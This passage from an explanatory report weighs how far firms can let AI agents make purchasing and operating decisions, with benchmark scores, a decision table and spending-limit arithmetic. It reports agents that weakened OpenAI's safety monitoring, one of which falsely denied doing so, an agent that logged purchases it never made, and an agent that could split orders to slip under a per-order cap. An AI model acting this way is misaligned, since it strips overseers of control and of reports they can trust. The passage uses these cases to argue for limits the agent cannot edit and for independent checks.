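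In broader tests, AI agents are improving fast but are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. This gain is very useful to a company that checks each result, but nearly six projects in ten still fell short.

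In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to rely on a model to review itself. Neither test covers purchasing, where the tasks are usually smaller but a company needs the agent to get hundreds of them right.

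### Where the line falls

The cases differ in how easily a company can undo a decision, how soon it sees the result, how much it can lose and how easily it can set a hard limit. The last row of the table adds the pump maker's choice of a new foundry for comparison. The entries are rough judgements.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | When does it see the result? | Possible loss | Hard limits |
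|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's stock orders | Partly, by ordering less next time | Days or weeks | Small per order, large if a fault repeats | Easy: quantity and spending |
| Terms with Walmart's small suppliers | At the next negotiation | At once for price, later for reliability | Small per supplier | Easy: a range of prices and payment dates |
| Cooling and valve settings | Usually within minutes | Minutes or hours | Small normally, very large in an accident | Easy: temperature, level and valve position |
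| Purchases and prices in an AI-run shop | Some of them | Days | Up to the money in its account | Easy for spending, hard for promises and legality |
| A new foundry for castings | Slowly and at high cost | Months | A stopped line and wasted tooling | Easy for price, hard for quality and reliability |

Whether a company lets software decide depends on more than the size of the possible loss. An accident in a chemical plant could cost far more than a bad batch of castings, but ENEOS was able to automate the valves because instruments measure the liquid level continuously and separate equipment can intervene if something goes wrong. No instrument measures whether a new foundry will still be reliable next year. Microsoft's server planning falls between these two cases, and its planners still confirm or override the optimiser's plan.

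Limits also work better when they don't depend on the model following them. Project Vend's agent could not pay for goods because it had no payment tool, but when it decided to stop offering discount codes, it resumed within days. OpenAI described a more serious failure in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In two cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it. A spending limit is therefore unreliable if the purchasing agent can edit it.

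The pump maker's rule that orders below $10,000 go out without review has a different gap, because it limits each order but not the total. If a fault made the software place 40 orders of $9,000 overnight, the company would owe $360,000 without the software having broken the rule. An agent could also split the $46,000 order for castings into five orders of $9,200. A second limit of $25,000 a week on all unreviewed orders would block the third order in either case. The most the company could spend before anyone noticed would then be

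**weekly limit × number of weeks between checks**

or $100,000 if somebody checks every four weeks. That person should look at the bank's records and the suppliers' confirmations instead of the agent's notes, since the agent in Fortune's test recorded purchases it had never made.
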